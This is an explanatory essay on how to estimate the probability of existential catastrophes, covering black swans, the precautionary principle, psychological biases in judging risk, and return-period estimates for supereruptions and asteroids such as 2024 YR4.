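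*Prediction* (2010) calls dragon kings a "frontal refutal" of the claim that black swans govern most systems. They refute less than that, because Sornette and Taleb define black swans differently. Sornette treats a black swan as an event that gives no advance sign of itself, while Taleb originally required that nothing in the past convincingly point even to its possibility. For someone who knows that crashes happen but can't see one coming, a crash is a black swan in Sornette's sense but not in Taleb's.

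For existential risks, the dragon king is most useful as a warning that a long record of minor crises could lead an estimator to set the chance of a huge one far too low. This could happen if the huge crisis amplifies itself, as a nuclear war might once both sides had begun to retaliate. It's much less clear that the theory's more hopeful claim, that warning signs can precede such events, applies to existential risks. Sornette found those signs in systems that had failed many times, such as markets, and there is no comparable record of extinct civilisations to study.

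### A foreseen danger can still surprise

People who call these hazards black swans have a good reply to the table, which is that we can foresee a kind of event and still be astonished by the one we get. In March 2020, when pandemics were already a familiar idea, Kay wrote that COVID-19 was a good example of radical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that probabilities can't capture. The historian Niall Ferguson classes both black swans and dragon kings as uncertainty rather than calculable risk. He points out that a pandemic sets off economic, social and political disasters in turn, so it isn't a single event.

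How much a surprise matters depends on what it is about. Surprise about timing does little harm to an estimate for the whole century. We can use a constant annual rate without knowing which year the event will come, just as an insurer can price fire insurance without knowing when a fire will happen.

Surprise about size is more serious, because an event counts as a catastrophe only above a certain size. An estimator might be right about how often pandemics occur but wrong about how many could kill a tenth of humanity. The rare, huge events in a heavy tail make that number hard to estimate.

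Surprise about the route to catastrophe can be worse still. After the first nuclear weapons were built in 1945, scientists took almost 40 years to realise that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. A 1960 estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war, based on blast, fire and fallout, would have left out what may be the main route. An estimate built from a chain of steps is too low whenever it misses a route, because it covers only the chains that somebody thought of. A rate taken from a long record of pandemics includes every route by which those pandemics began, even those that historians never identified. The hazards near the bottom of the table are the ones estimated from chains of steps.

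So calling a hazard "foreseen" means only that there is some basis for estimating its probability, and the estimate could still be far off.

### What to do about a true black swan

The last row of the table can't be empty. Ord observes that scientists a hundred years ago hadn't conceived of most of the risks that now look largest. It would be surprising if scientists had now thought of every large risk.

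Taleb's answer is to take precautions without waiting for a probability. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the global environment unless its safety is nearly certain. Those who want to take the action must prove it's safe. The principle is for cases of ruin, meaning losses that are irreversible and spread through the whole system. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still applies to everything else.

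Taleb and colleagues argue partly from repetition. The formula behind Rees's worry about millions of dangerous individuals applies here, with repeated exposures in place of people. If each exposure carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance is about 1 percent after 100 exposures and 63 percent after 10,000, and it approaches certainty as the exposures continue. A society that accepts one such gamble as reasonable has no obvious reason to refuse the next, so Taleb and colleagues want it to treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. The formula doesn't fully support this, because it assumes that the chance per exposure stays the same. If that chance halved with each exposure because people were learning to be safer, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000.

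They also argue that ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinitely bad. Any nonzero chance of ruin then carries an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know the probability and only has to show that the harm could spread everywhere, often by studying how connected a system is. On this view, people who distrust scientific models of the climate should be more cautious than those who trust them, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

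One objection is that a decision implies a probability whether or not the person making it wants to give one. Suppose a government refuses to spend $10 million on a food reserve that might prevent a loss it values at $1 trillion. If it is simply weighing expected costs, it is acting as though the reserve had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the loss. Paté-Cornell gives the textbook argument that anyone whose choices obey von Neumann's axioms of rationality has to combine ignorance and chance into a single Bayesian probability. But the implied figure may be worthless as evidence of how likely a famine is, because the government may have refused for another reason, such as no minister having read the proposal.

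*Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction* argues that people can't assign a probability to a possibility nobody has imagined. This is true of each particular possibility, and nobody in 1900 could have assigned a probability to nuclear winter. But someone in 1900 could have estimated the probability that a danger nobody had yet thought of would appear by 2000, and zero would have been a bad estimate. An allowance for unforeseen causes is an estimate of this kind, because it gives a probability for a whole category of dangers without naming any of them.

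The other objection is that precaution can forbid too much. Almost any action might conceivably end in disaster, so a rule against any chance of infinite harm seems to forbid everything. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this and answer that a person crossing the road risks only one life, and the harm doesn't spread. They would apply the principle only where the exposure is systemic and the tails are fat, so it doesn't cover vaccination or small amounts of nuclear power. They do apply it to genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread irreversibly.

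To draw this boundary, they have to rely on the probabilities they hoped to do without. They treat the risk from ordinary natural events as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of them. That is an estimate from a track record, and it is biased toward safety because nobody would be around to report a failure. They also say that in a thin-tailed domain, a rise in the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ isn't very worrying. If ruin were infinitely bad, both figures would imply an infinite expected loss. So they too ignore a chance of ruin when it is small enough, and they differ from their critics over where to draw the line and who has to prove which side of it a technology falls on.

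The principle is also hard to apply when both choices are dangerous. Its proponents dismiss the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They may be right that better farm policy would prevent famine more safely. But suppose a disease threatened the world's staple crops and only a modified variety resisted it. Ruin would then be possible with or without the new crop. A rule against any risk of ruin would forbid both options, so someone would have to judge which was more likely to end in ruin.

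The principle works best for deciding whether to release something new that will spread everywhere and can't be recalled, which is what it was designed for. Its advice to build barriers that stop shocks from spreading should also help against causes nobody has thought of. It is much less useful for natural hazards, which nobody proposes to introduce, and it calls for caution about adding new interventions to ward off a threat. It also can't determine how a government should divide money between asteroids and vaccines.

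### How the methods compare

For hazards that people have foreseen, the choice is between methods of estimating their probability. Beard and colleagues rated ten such methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could use it), and utility (whether the results help people set policy).

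| Method | What it involves | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasoning from, for example, the present generation's place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Rates from past events, or a simple chain of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Working back from a disaster to the failures that could cause it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
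| Bayesian networks | Similar, but allowing failures to affect each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Extending, for example, a climate or epidemic model to extremes | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averaging many people's judgments | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
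| Weighted surveys | Giving some people's judgments more weight, for example for past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Training experts, or having them discuss and revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Letting people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method came out best on all four criteria, and each scored low or very low on at least one. Beard and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose according to their purpose and resources. But a reader who only wants to know how far to trust a number can ignore accessibility, which matters only to the researcher. Adapted large-scale models are at the top on the other three criteria. However, such models need a mechanism that scientists already understand, and Beard and colleagues found them in use only for asteroids, pandemics and climate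 change, not for the hazards with the worst evidence.

The table of hazards relies heavily on toy models, and one disagreement helps explain their low marks. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of laboratory research on influenza starting a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. The model was easy to follow, but its result depended almost entirely on the numbers each group put into it.

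The ratings are informal, and Beard and colleagues couldn't check them against outcomes, so a method rated highly for rigour could still give the wrong probability of extinction. But they were right to judge individual opinion harshly, a category that includes Rees's estimate of 50 percent and Bostrom's of 25 percent. They note that a few hours of training can teach most people to say reliably how uncertain they are, but few of those who had published a personal estimate mentioned having had any.

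## Check what intuition gets wrong

Anyone who makes a personal estimate of a catastrophe's probability, or decides whether to believe someone else's, starts with a feeling about how likely it is. Psychologists have measured the errors in such feelings for half a century, but nearly all of their experiments concern ordinary dangers such as floods, car crashes and disease. An estimator therefore needs to learn which errors people make and judge whether they would make the same ones about the end of civilisation.

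### Experience and hindsight

Bostrom argues against relying on intuition to judge the risk of extinction, because people learned about danger by trial and error and have had no such practice with extinction. He adds that even the worst disasters they learned from, such as the Black Death and the world wars, did not determine the long-term fate of the species.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 survey of the psychology, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky follows Taleb in blaming two biases for the failure to prepare for black swans. One is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can remember an extinction, so extinction seems unlikely. The other is hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was after learning the outcome. If past disasters look predictable, people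 conclude that they will see the next one coming too. After the September 11 attacks, for example, the American authorities banned box-cutters from aeroplanes, which guarded only against a repeat of the same attack.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that people underestimate risks comes from flood plains. Residents often refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and managers tend to treat the largest flood they have recently seen as the largest they need to worry about. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also make people feel safe enough to drop their precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Yudkowsky concludes that people treat small disasters as an upper limit, when they should treat them as a sign that larger ones are possible. Someone who had lived through several mild epidemics might make the same mistake about pandemics.

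### What people think kills them

The best-known measurements of how people judge risk partly suggest the opposite. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. Participants could usually pick the bigger killer if it caused at least twice as many deaths as the other, but some of their errors were enormous. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only about a fifth of each group chose strokes. The students' typical answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

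In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate, given the figure for vehicles | Typical estimate, given the figure for electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
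| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups greatly overestimated deaths from the rare causes and greatly underestimated deaths from the common ones. The actual figures in the table differ by a factor of 369,000, but the estimates of the people who heard about vehicles differ by a factor of only 68. If the pattern held for existential risks, people would overestimate the very small ones, such as the risk from asteroids. Ignorance alone could explain the high estimates for rare causes, because someone who has no idea how many people die of botulism can't guess below zero but can easily guess several hundred.

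Lichtenstein and colleagues also reached a far more famous conclusion, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones. They meant relative to other causes of similar frequency, so homicide counts as overestimated even though typical estimates were less than half the real number of deaths. They suspected that newspaper coverage was the cause, since newspapers reported homicides almost ten times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common.

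Later evidence has weakened that conclusion. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared the original American data with a later German study and a later Swiss one. The media gave dramatic deaths too much attention in all three countries, but people overestimated dramatic causes more than undramatic ones only in the American data. Across the three studies together, the evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of cause by about seven to one. The deaths people knew of among their friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did, which suggests that people discount what they see on the news.

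Pachur tested only whether people rank the causes correctly, so his result is compatible with the finding that they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. But it weakens any argument that people must be exaggerating existential risks because films and newspapers are full of them. It's hard to say what should replace that argument, because people who judge a danger by the victims they know will know of none for human extinction, and they might then treat the risk as zero or fall back on the films.

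### The drawbridge

The evidence for hindsight bias is stronger. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on a real lawsuit over a drawbridge in Buffalo, New York, and the damage caused by ice and a blocked river. In a mock hearing set before the winter, some participants decided whether the city should pay someone to tend the bridge. Others heard the same expert testimony as jurors in a mock trial set after the disaster, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not hiring anyone. Under the instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

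*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24 percent of people without hindsight thought the city should hire a bridge tender, while 57 percent of those who knew about the disaster found that it should have. In another version of the trial, the judge warned jurors about the danger of hindsight, but this made no significant difference. But a law article, *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022), describes a pre-jury instruction as a promising way to reduce the bias.

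Hindsight makes whatever actually happened seem more likely, so it can make people too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. In an earlier experiment that Yudkowsky describes, students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Different groups heard that it had ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Each group thought the ending it had heard was more predictable than the other groups did. The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, so hindsight would tempt someone looking back to think that peace had been likely all along. Anyone who estimates the risk from a list of near misses has to correct for this bias, and the correction raises the estimate.

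### Very small chances and very large harms

People also judge size poorly by intuition. In a 1993 study, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people picture a single oil-covered bird and answer according to how they feel about it. Others think people have a fixed sum in mind for the environment, or that they are paying for the satisfaction of giving.

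This experiment tests how people value a harm, so it can't show that they misjudge the probability of a catastrophe. But people's valuations also respond weakly to changes in the chance of death. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of about 600, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* reports that people may value removing two frightening risks almost equally even if one is 20 times as likely as the other.

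People can judge low probabilities better with help. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chances of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They concluded that to judge the difference between low probabilities, people need fairly rich context, including comparisons with other risks on the same scale, such as car accidents.

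An estimator can apply this advice to asteroids. The long-run chance that one at least 1 km across hits the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 5,000. That is a little lower than an American's chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident in a single year in the early 1970s, which was about 1 in 3,700 by the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used. After allowing for the asteroids that astronomers have tracked, the chance of an impact this century is roughly 1 in 100,000. By the same death rates, the chance of being killed by lightning was about 1 in 1.9 million a year. Over a hundred years at that rate, it would be 1 in 19,000, about five times the chance of an impact. These comparisons don't make the estimate more accurate, but they help the reader grasp the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000.

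### The question changes the answer

The researchers in the study of deaths gave people accurate figures to help them, but the figures shifted their estimates. People told of 50,000 road deaths gave higher estimates than the others for 34 of the 41 causes, and their estimate for botulism was more than four times as high. This is an example of anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little.

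Even an irrelevant number can influence an estimate. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members. When they then estimated the actual percentage, the median answer was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

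A survey that asks whether the risk of extinction is above or below 10 percent anchors answers to that figure. Asking for a percentage might have a subtler effect, because it encourages whole numbers. Someone who thinks an asteroid disaster is extremely unlikely may write "1 percent" because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, without noticing that it is 1,000 times as high as 1 in 100,000. Asking the same person for odds, or for a comparison with the risk from lightning, can show whether she means the number she wrote. If her answers differ by a factor of a hundred, she has only a vague feeling that the risk is low, and neither figure deserves much weight.

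### Why the errors run both ways

People on flood plains ignore floods, yet people in a survey overestimated deaths from them. How people learn about a danger may partly explain this apparent contradiction. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues found that people give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience, and too much when somebody describes the odds.

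Experience misleads because rare events usually don't happen in a short run of trials. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98 percent and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2 percent. It loses $10.20 on average each time, but about half of the people who made it 34 times would see only profits, and might reasonably feel that it was safe.

Descriptions have the opposite effect. *Exaggerated Risk* summarises a standard finding from studies of gambling, that people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. This doesn't mean that they believe the wrong number. A person may accept that a risk is 1 percent and still pay as much to avoid it as someone who weighs probabilities accurately would pay to avoid a 5 percent risk. But some people ignore small risks altogether. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory experiments on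 insurance in which many participants bid nothing for cover, apparently because they thought the chance of a loss was too small to bother with.

Nobody has experienced an existential catastrophe, so people know of the possibility only from descriptions. The finding about experience therefore suggests that people who have never read about these hazards will ignore them. The finding about descriptions suggests that the same people will worry too much just after reading a vivid account, which could happen within the same week.

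Adding detail can also inflate a probability estimate. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and gave significantly higher probabilities. But the two events together can't be more likely than the break in relations alone, because relations break off in every case where both happen. In a study of terrorism insurance, students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, while another group would pay only $7.44 to cover the whole trip. In the same way, a detailed story about a stolen virus can seem more likely than "a pandemic from any cause".

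But Yudkowsky points out that reassurance can be too detailed as well. A plan to prevent disaster that relies on a treaty, inspectors and a timely defence may sound convincing because it is so specific, but it fails if any part fails. He also notes that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, and extinction could come from any of several causes.

People's feelings about a technology also affect how risky they think it is. In one set of experiments, people who learned that a technology had larger benefits also judged it less risky, although they were told nothing about its risks. Yudkowsky noticed this in himself. He expected more good from artificial intelligence than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it, though he worried about engineered viruses. After studying the subject in detail, he still expected the same benefits,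 but he came to fear the most powerful technologies most. Someone who disliked AI from the start would presumably have overestimated its risks.

Finally, people are too sure of whatever they believe. In a 1977 study, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 percent of the time. Such overconfidence would make people too complacent if they think catastrophe is impossible and too gloomy if they think it is certain.

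### Pinker's case against doom

Steven Pinker, who bet against Rees, thinks people err towards gloom overall. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he complains that people have feared for decades that overpopulation, pollution or nuclear war would end civilisation, and that the list of existential threats has recently grown much longer.

Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the catastrophes, so he thinks a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 mostly measures the confidence of the person who states it. Availability bias inflates that confidence, as does a general tendency to dwell on bad news. Audiences also reward pessimism, because they see people who predict disaster as serious and calmer people as naive. He cites polls in which 15 percent of people worldwide, and between a quarter and a third of Americans, expected to see the end of the world. If those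 polls are even roughly right, many people's estimates are far higher than most specialists would defend.

Pinker's favourite false alarm is the Y2K bug. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and in the late 1990s experts warned that banks, power plants and even missiles might fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Pinker doubts that the repairs prevented a disaster, because many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no serious trouble either. This comparison is better evidence than the lack of failures alone, because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the repairs. It doesn't prove that all the repairs were unnecessary, since the systems people repaired may have been the ones most likely to fail.

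His critics reply that he offers no evidence that existential risk researchers have inflated their estimates, and that those researchers know about the biases he describes. They accuse him of confusing scientists' warnings with religious prophecies, which rest on different grounds. They also list biases that would push estimates down, including the observation selection effect. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a response to his book, accuses him of normalcy bias, the assumption that things will carry on as before, because he takes comfort from the small part biological weapons have played in war since a 1972 treaty banned them.

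This evidence weakens both sides' arguments. Pinker relies on availability, and has illustrated it with people's supposed belief that tornadoes kill more Americans than asthma. In the 1978 study, a small majority of the students did make this mistake, but 68 percent of the League members got it right, and Pachur found no support in later data for the wider claim about dramatic deaths. Pinker's critics rely too much on researchers' awareness of bias. Lichtenstein's team told participants what caused their errors and asked them to avoid those errors, but they could not, and the judge's warning didn't help the jurors in the drawbridge case.

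The record of failed prophecies is a good reason to be suspicious of confident predictions with no mechanism behind them, but it is little evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Bostrom adds that a bias towards dramatic stories might even make people underestimate the total risk. Films usually give the heroes a chance to win, so people who had learned about the future from films would find it far-fetched that humanity could suddenly die out without warning. Correcting for that bias would raise the probability they give to dull scenarios and lower the probability they give to exciting ones.

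People can also worry too much about some risks and too little about others. In an undated summary, CSER says that people in rich countries fret about air crashes and traces of carcinogens in food, but neglect disasters that have never happened and could devastate the world if they happened once. This is compatible with much of what Pinker says about everyday fears and with what Yudkowsky says about unprecedented disasters.

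Yudkowsky warns that any true idea a person finds uncomfortable will resemble at least one known bias. Showing that someone has a motive or a habit that could lead to error doesn't show that their conclusion is false. He thinks critics should find the factual mistakes first and explain the psychology afterwards.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular environment and a chance to learn from it, help decide how much of the argument against intuition to accept. They fit another result from the 1978 study, in which Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated their comparisons with common English words and with occupations. People judged the frequency of words best, occupations less well and causes of death worst. The researchers suggested this was because people encounter many words every day, fewer people at work and even fewer deaths. Nobody has experienced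 human extinction, so it would come at the far end of this scale.

The conditions apply to a particular judgment, not to a person's expertise as a whole. An epidemiologist who has followed dozens of outbreaks may have a good sense of whether a new one will spread, but she has had no feedback on whether an outbreak could end civilisation. An astronomer may be in the same position with asteroids.

Expertise in a neighbouring subject can also produce unjustified confidence. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of this was only 1 in 128. (They may have shared a mistaken theory, in which case their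 errors were not independent.)

Training reduces overconfidence, but much of it remains at the extreme probabilities that matter here. In one experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing the true answer, so about 2 percent of the answers should have fallen outside. Before training, 34 percent did. After feedback and a long explanation of the problem, 19 percent still did.

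So the argument that intuition can't assess existential risks holds up, as long as it means unaided intuition about the probability of the whole catastrophe. The evidence is indirect. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk itself, and some of the older findings have turned out to be weaker than their fame suggests. But people who misjudge deaths from stroke by a factor of 20 or more are unlikely to do better with an event that has never happened. The argument doesn't justify raising every estimate or lowering every estimate. An estimator who raises her figure because she has read that people are complacent, or lowers it because she has read that they are alarmist, may well make it less accurate.

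The argument also holds if existential risks are not black swans. People misjudge tornadoes, botulism, river floods and accidents at chemical plants, even though all of these dangers are foreseen and several have well-measured rates. Where records exist, people can use them to correct their intuition. A student who feels that accidents kill more people than strokes can look up the death statistics, and an estimator who has no feel for asteroids can use the record of impacts. She has no such record for a takeover by artificial intelligence, and her untrained feeling about it is no better than her feeling about asteroids.

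## Natural hazards: use the record of past events

To estimate the risk from asteroids and supereruptions, we can start from a count of past events instead of relying mostly on intuition. Both leave traces in rock, and astronomers can see most of the large asteroids that might hit the Earth. Converting a count into a probability is easy. Most of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the record and from not knowing how many people would survive.

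### From a return period to a probability

Geologists often express how rare an event is as a return period, the average time between one event and the next. The annual rate r is one divided by the return period in years, and 1 − e^(−rT) again gives the chance of at least one event in T years. The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next, so the chance for the coming century is the same whether the last event was 500 or 50,000 years ago. When rT is small, the formula gives almost exactly rT, so the chance for a century is about 100 divided by the return period.

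Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, put the return period of supereruptions at 17,000 years. They define a supereruption as one that throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. The chance of one in a century is then

1 − e^(−100/17,000) ≈ 0.0059

or about 1 in 170. For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 it is about 1 in 230. But their 95 percent interval for the return period runs from 5,200 to 48,000 years, so the chance for a century could be as high as 1 in 50 or as low as 1 in 480.

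The interval is wide because the record contains few supereruptions. Rougier and colleagues used a database of 1,379 large eruptions from the last 100,000 years, but the older part has many gaps because deposits erode and geologists haven't found them all. They therefore counted eruptions of each size only over the period for which the list looked complete, which was roughly the last 2,000 years for most sizes. For the largest eruptions they had to use the whole 100,000 years, and they had only four eruptions in the band around supereruption size.

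Four eruptions are too few to give a reliable rate, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to eruptions of all sizes and used it to estimate the rate of supereruptions. The curve suggests that the band should contain about 12 eruptions. They suspect that up to eight more have not been identified, so the 17,000-year figure depends partly on eruptions that nobody has found.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the gaps in the record of smaller eruptions are obvious. The alternative is to use only supereruptions, as Mason and colleagues did in 2004. From 42 of them over 36 million years, they estimated a return period of between 45,000 and 714,000 years. Rougier and colleagues think this is too long because so many of the older deposits must have eroded or been buried. But they concede that a smooth curve would be unsuitable if supereruptions worked by a different mechanism from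 smaller eruptions, as Sornette claims of his dragon kings. Their interval doesn't account for that possibility, so a reader who gives it some weight would need a wider one.

### Counting the asteroids themselves

There are two ways to estimate the rate of asteroid impacts. The familiar figure of 1 in 5,000 per century for an asteroid 1 to 10 km across comes from the record of past impacts. The other way is to estimate how many such asteroids there are and multiply by the chance that a given one hits the Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids near the Earth's orbit, puts the number larger than 1 km at 830, give or take 60. Each has a chance of about 2 in a billion per year of hitting the Earth, which gives one impact in roughly 600,000 years. The model's more careful calculation gives 640,000 years, or 1 in 6,400 per century. The two methods could have given very different rates,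 so their close agreement is reassuring.

The rate is less certain for larger asteroids. *NEOMOD 3* implies that one above 5 km hits about every 33 million years, while *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (2021) gives a range of 30 to 60 million years. A 1994 estimate was 6 million years. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) quotes Ord's figure of a 1 in 1.5 million chance per century of an impact by an asteroid of 10 km or more, the size usually associated with mass extinction.

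| Event | Return period in years | Chance in an average century | Chance in the next century, after tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supereruption | 17,000 (5,200 to 48,000) | 1 in 170 (1 in 50 to 1 in 480) | No equivalent |
| Asteroid of 1 to 10 km | 500,000 to 640,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Asteroid of 10 km or more | 150 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |

The last column shows how much the surveys have achieved. Newberry points out that if current models of the asteroid population are right, astronomers may already have tracked every asteroid above 1 km, and the remaining risk comes from the chance that the models are wrong. The surveys have done much less for comets, which spend most of their time too far from the Sun to be seen. Ord thinks the risk from comets may be about as large as the remaining risk from asteroids, so the total for both would be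 roughly double the 1 in 120,000.

Nobody can predict volcanic eruptions a century ahead, so anyone estimating their probability has to use the long-run rate of eruptions.

### How one asteroid's odds rose and collapsed

Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can replace the general rate with a probability for that object. This probability can rise for a time and then fall almost to zero, as it did for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. The published probability that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose from 1.2 percent to 2.3 and then 2.6 percent, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). On 18 February 2025 it reached 3.1 percent, which NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes as the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object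 of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5 percent the next day and 0.28 percent the day after. By 24 February it was 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000, according to the final notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, IAWN (2025).

The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained the pattern while the odds were still rising. Astronomers can only predict the region where the asteroid will be in 2032, and each new observation shrinks that region. As long as the Earth is still inside, it takes up a larger share of the region, so the odds of an impact rise. If the region shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, the odds drop almost to zero.

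The estimated odds of an impact on the Moon also rose before falling to almost zero, but more slowly. As the odds for the Earth fell, those for the Moon rose from 0.8 percent to 1.7 percent, and later to about 4 percent. By then the asteroid was too faint for telescopes on the ground, which would not see it again until 2028. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) described how astronomers might observe the collision, which would have made a crater about 1 km wide. A month later the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid, and de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculated that it will miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 ± 800 km, so the odds of a lunar impact in 2032 are now effectively zero. They also ruled out any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years.

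Their figures are detailed enough to reproduce the calculation. They give the asteroid's predicted position along a single line, and it will hit the Moon if it crosses that line between −260,500 and −257,870 km. Before the new observations, the prediction was −269,000 km with a standard error of 23,000 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of impact was about 4.2 percent. Halving the standard error without moving the prediction would have raised that to about 6 percent. The new observations cut the standard error by a factor of 32, to 720 km, and moved the prediction to −280,610 km, which is 28 standard errors from the nearest point at which the asteroid would hit the Moon.

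The astronomers could have been right to say 3.1 percent even though the odds later fell. If their probabilities are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1 percent will miss, and the odds for each of those must fall to zero at some point. The alarming rise is also consistent with sound probabilities. At any given moment a small rise may be more likely than a fall, but the fall would be much bigger, so the two balance on average. So a rise doesn't mean that the odds will keep rising.

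None of these were the odds of a global catastrophe, because an asteroid of this size would not threaten people on other continents. It could devastate a region, as one probably did in Siberia in 1908.

### Whether the event would end humanity

The size of the asteroid matters because a rate for impacts isn't a rate for extinctions. The estimator needs two numbers:

P(extinction from a hazard) = P(event) × P(extinction if the event happens)

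Writers easily confuse the chance of a disaster with the chance that it ends humanity. Newberry assumes that an asteroid of 10 km or more would have at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, and he stresses that scientists don't agree that it could. Later in the same report, he gives 1 in 150 million as the chance of an impact "leading to human extinction" in the next century, but that is the chance of the impact itself. At his assumed minimum of 1 percent, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 15 billion.

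NASA estimated in 1992 that a smaller asteroid, 1 to 10 km across, could kill a quarter of the world's population, which would be a global catastrophe by any of the usual thresholds. But other researchers think the impact of a 1 km asteroid would not be a global catastrophe.

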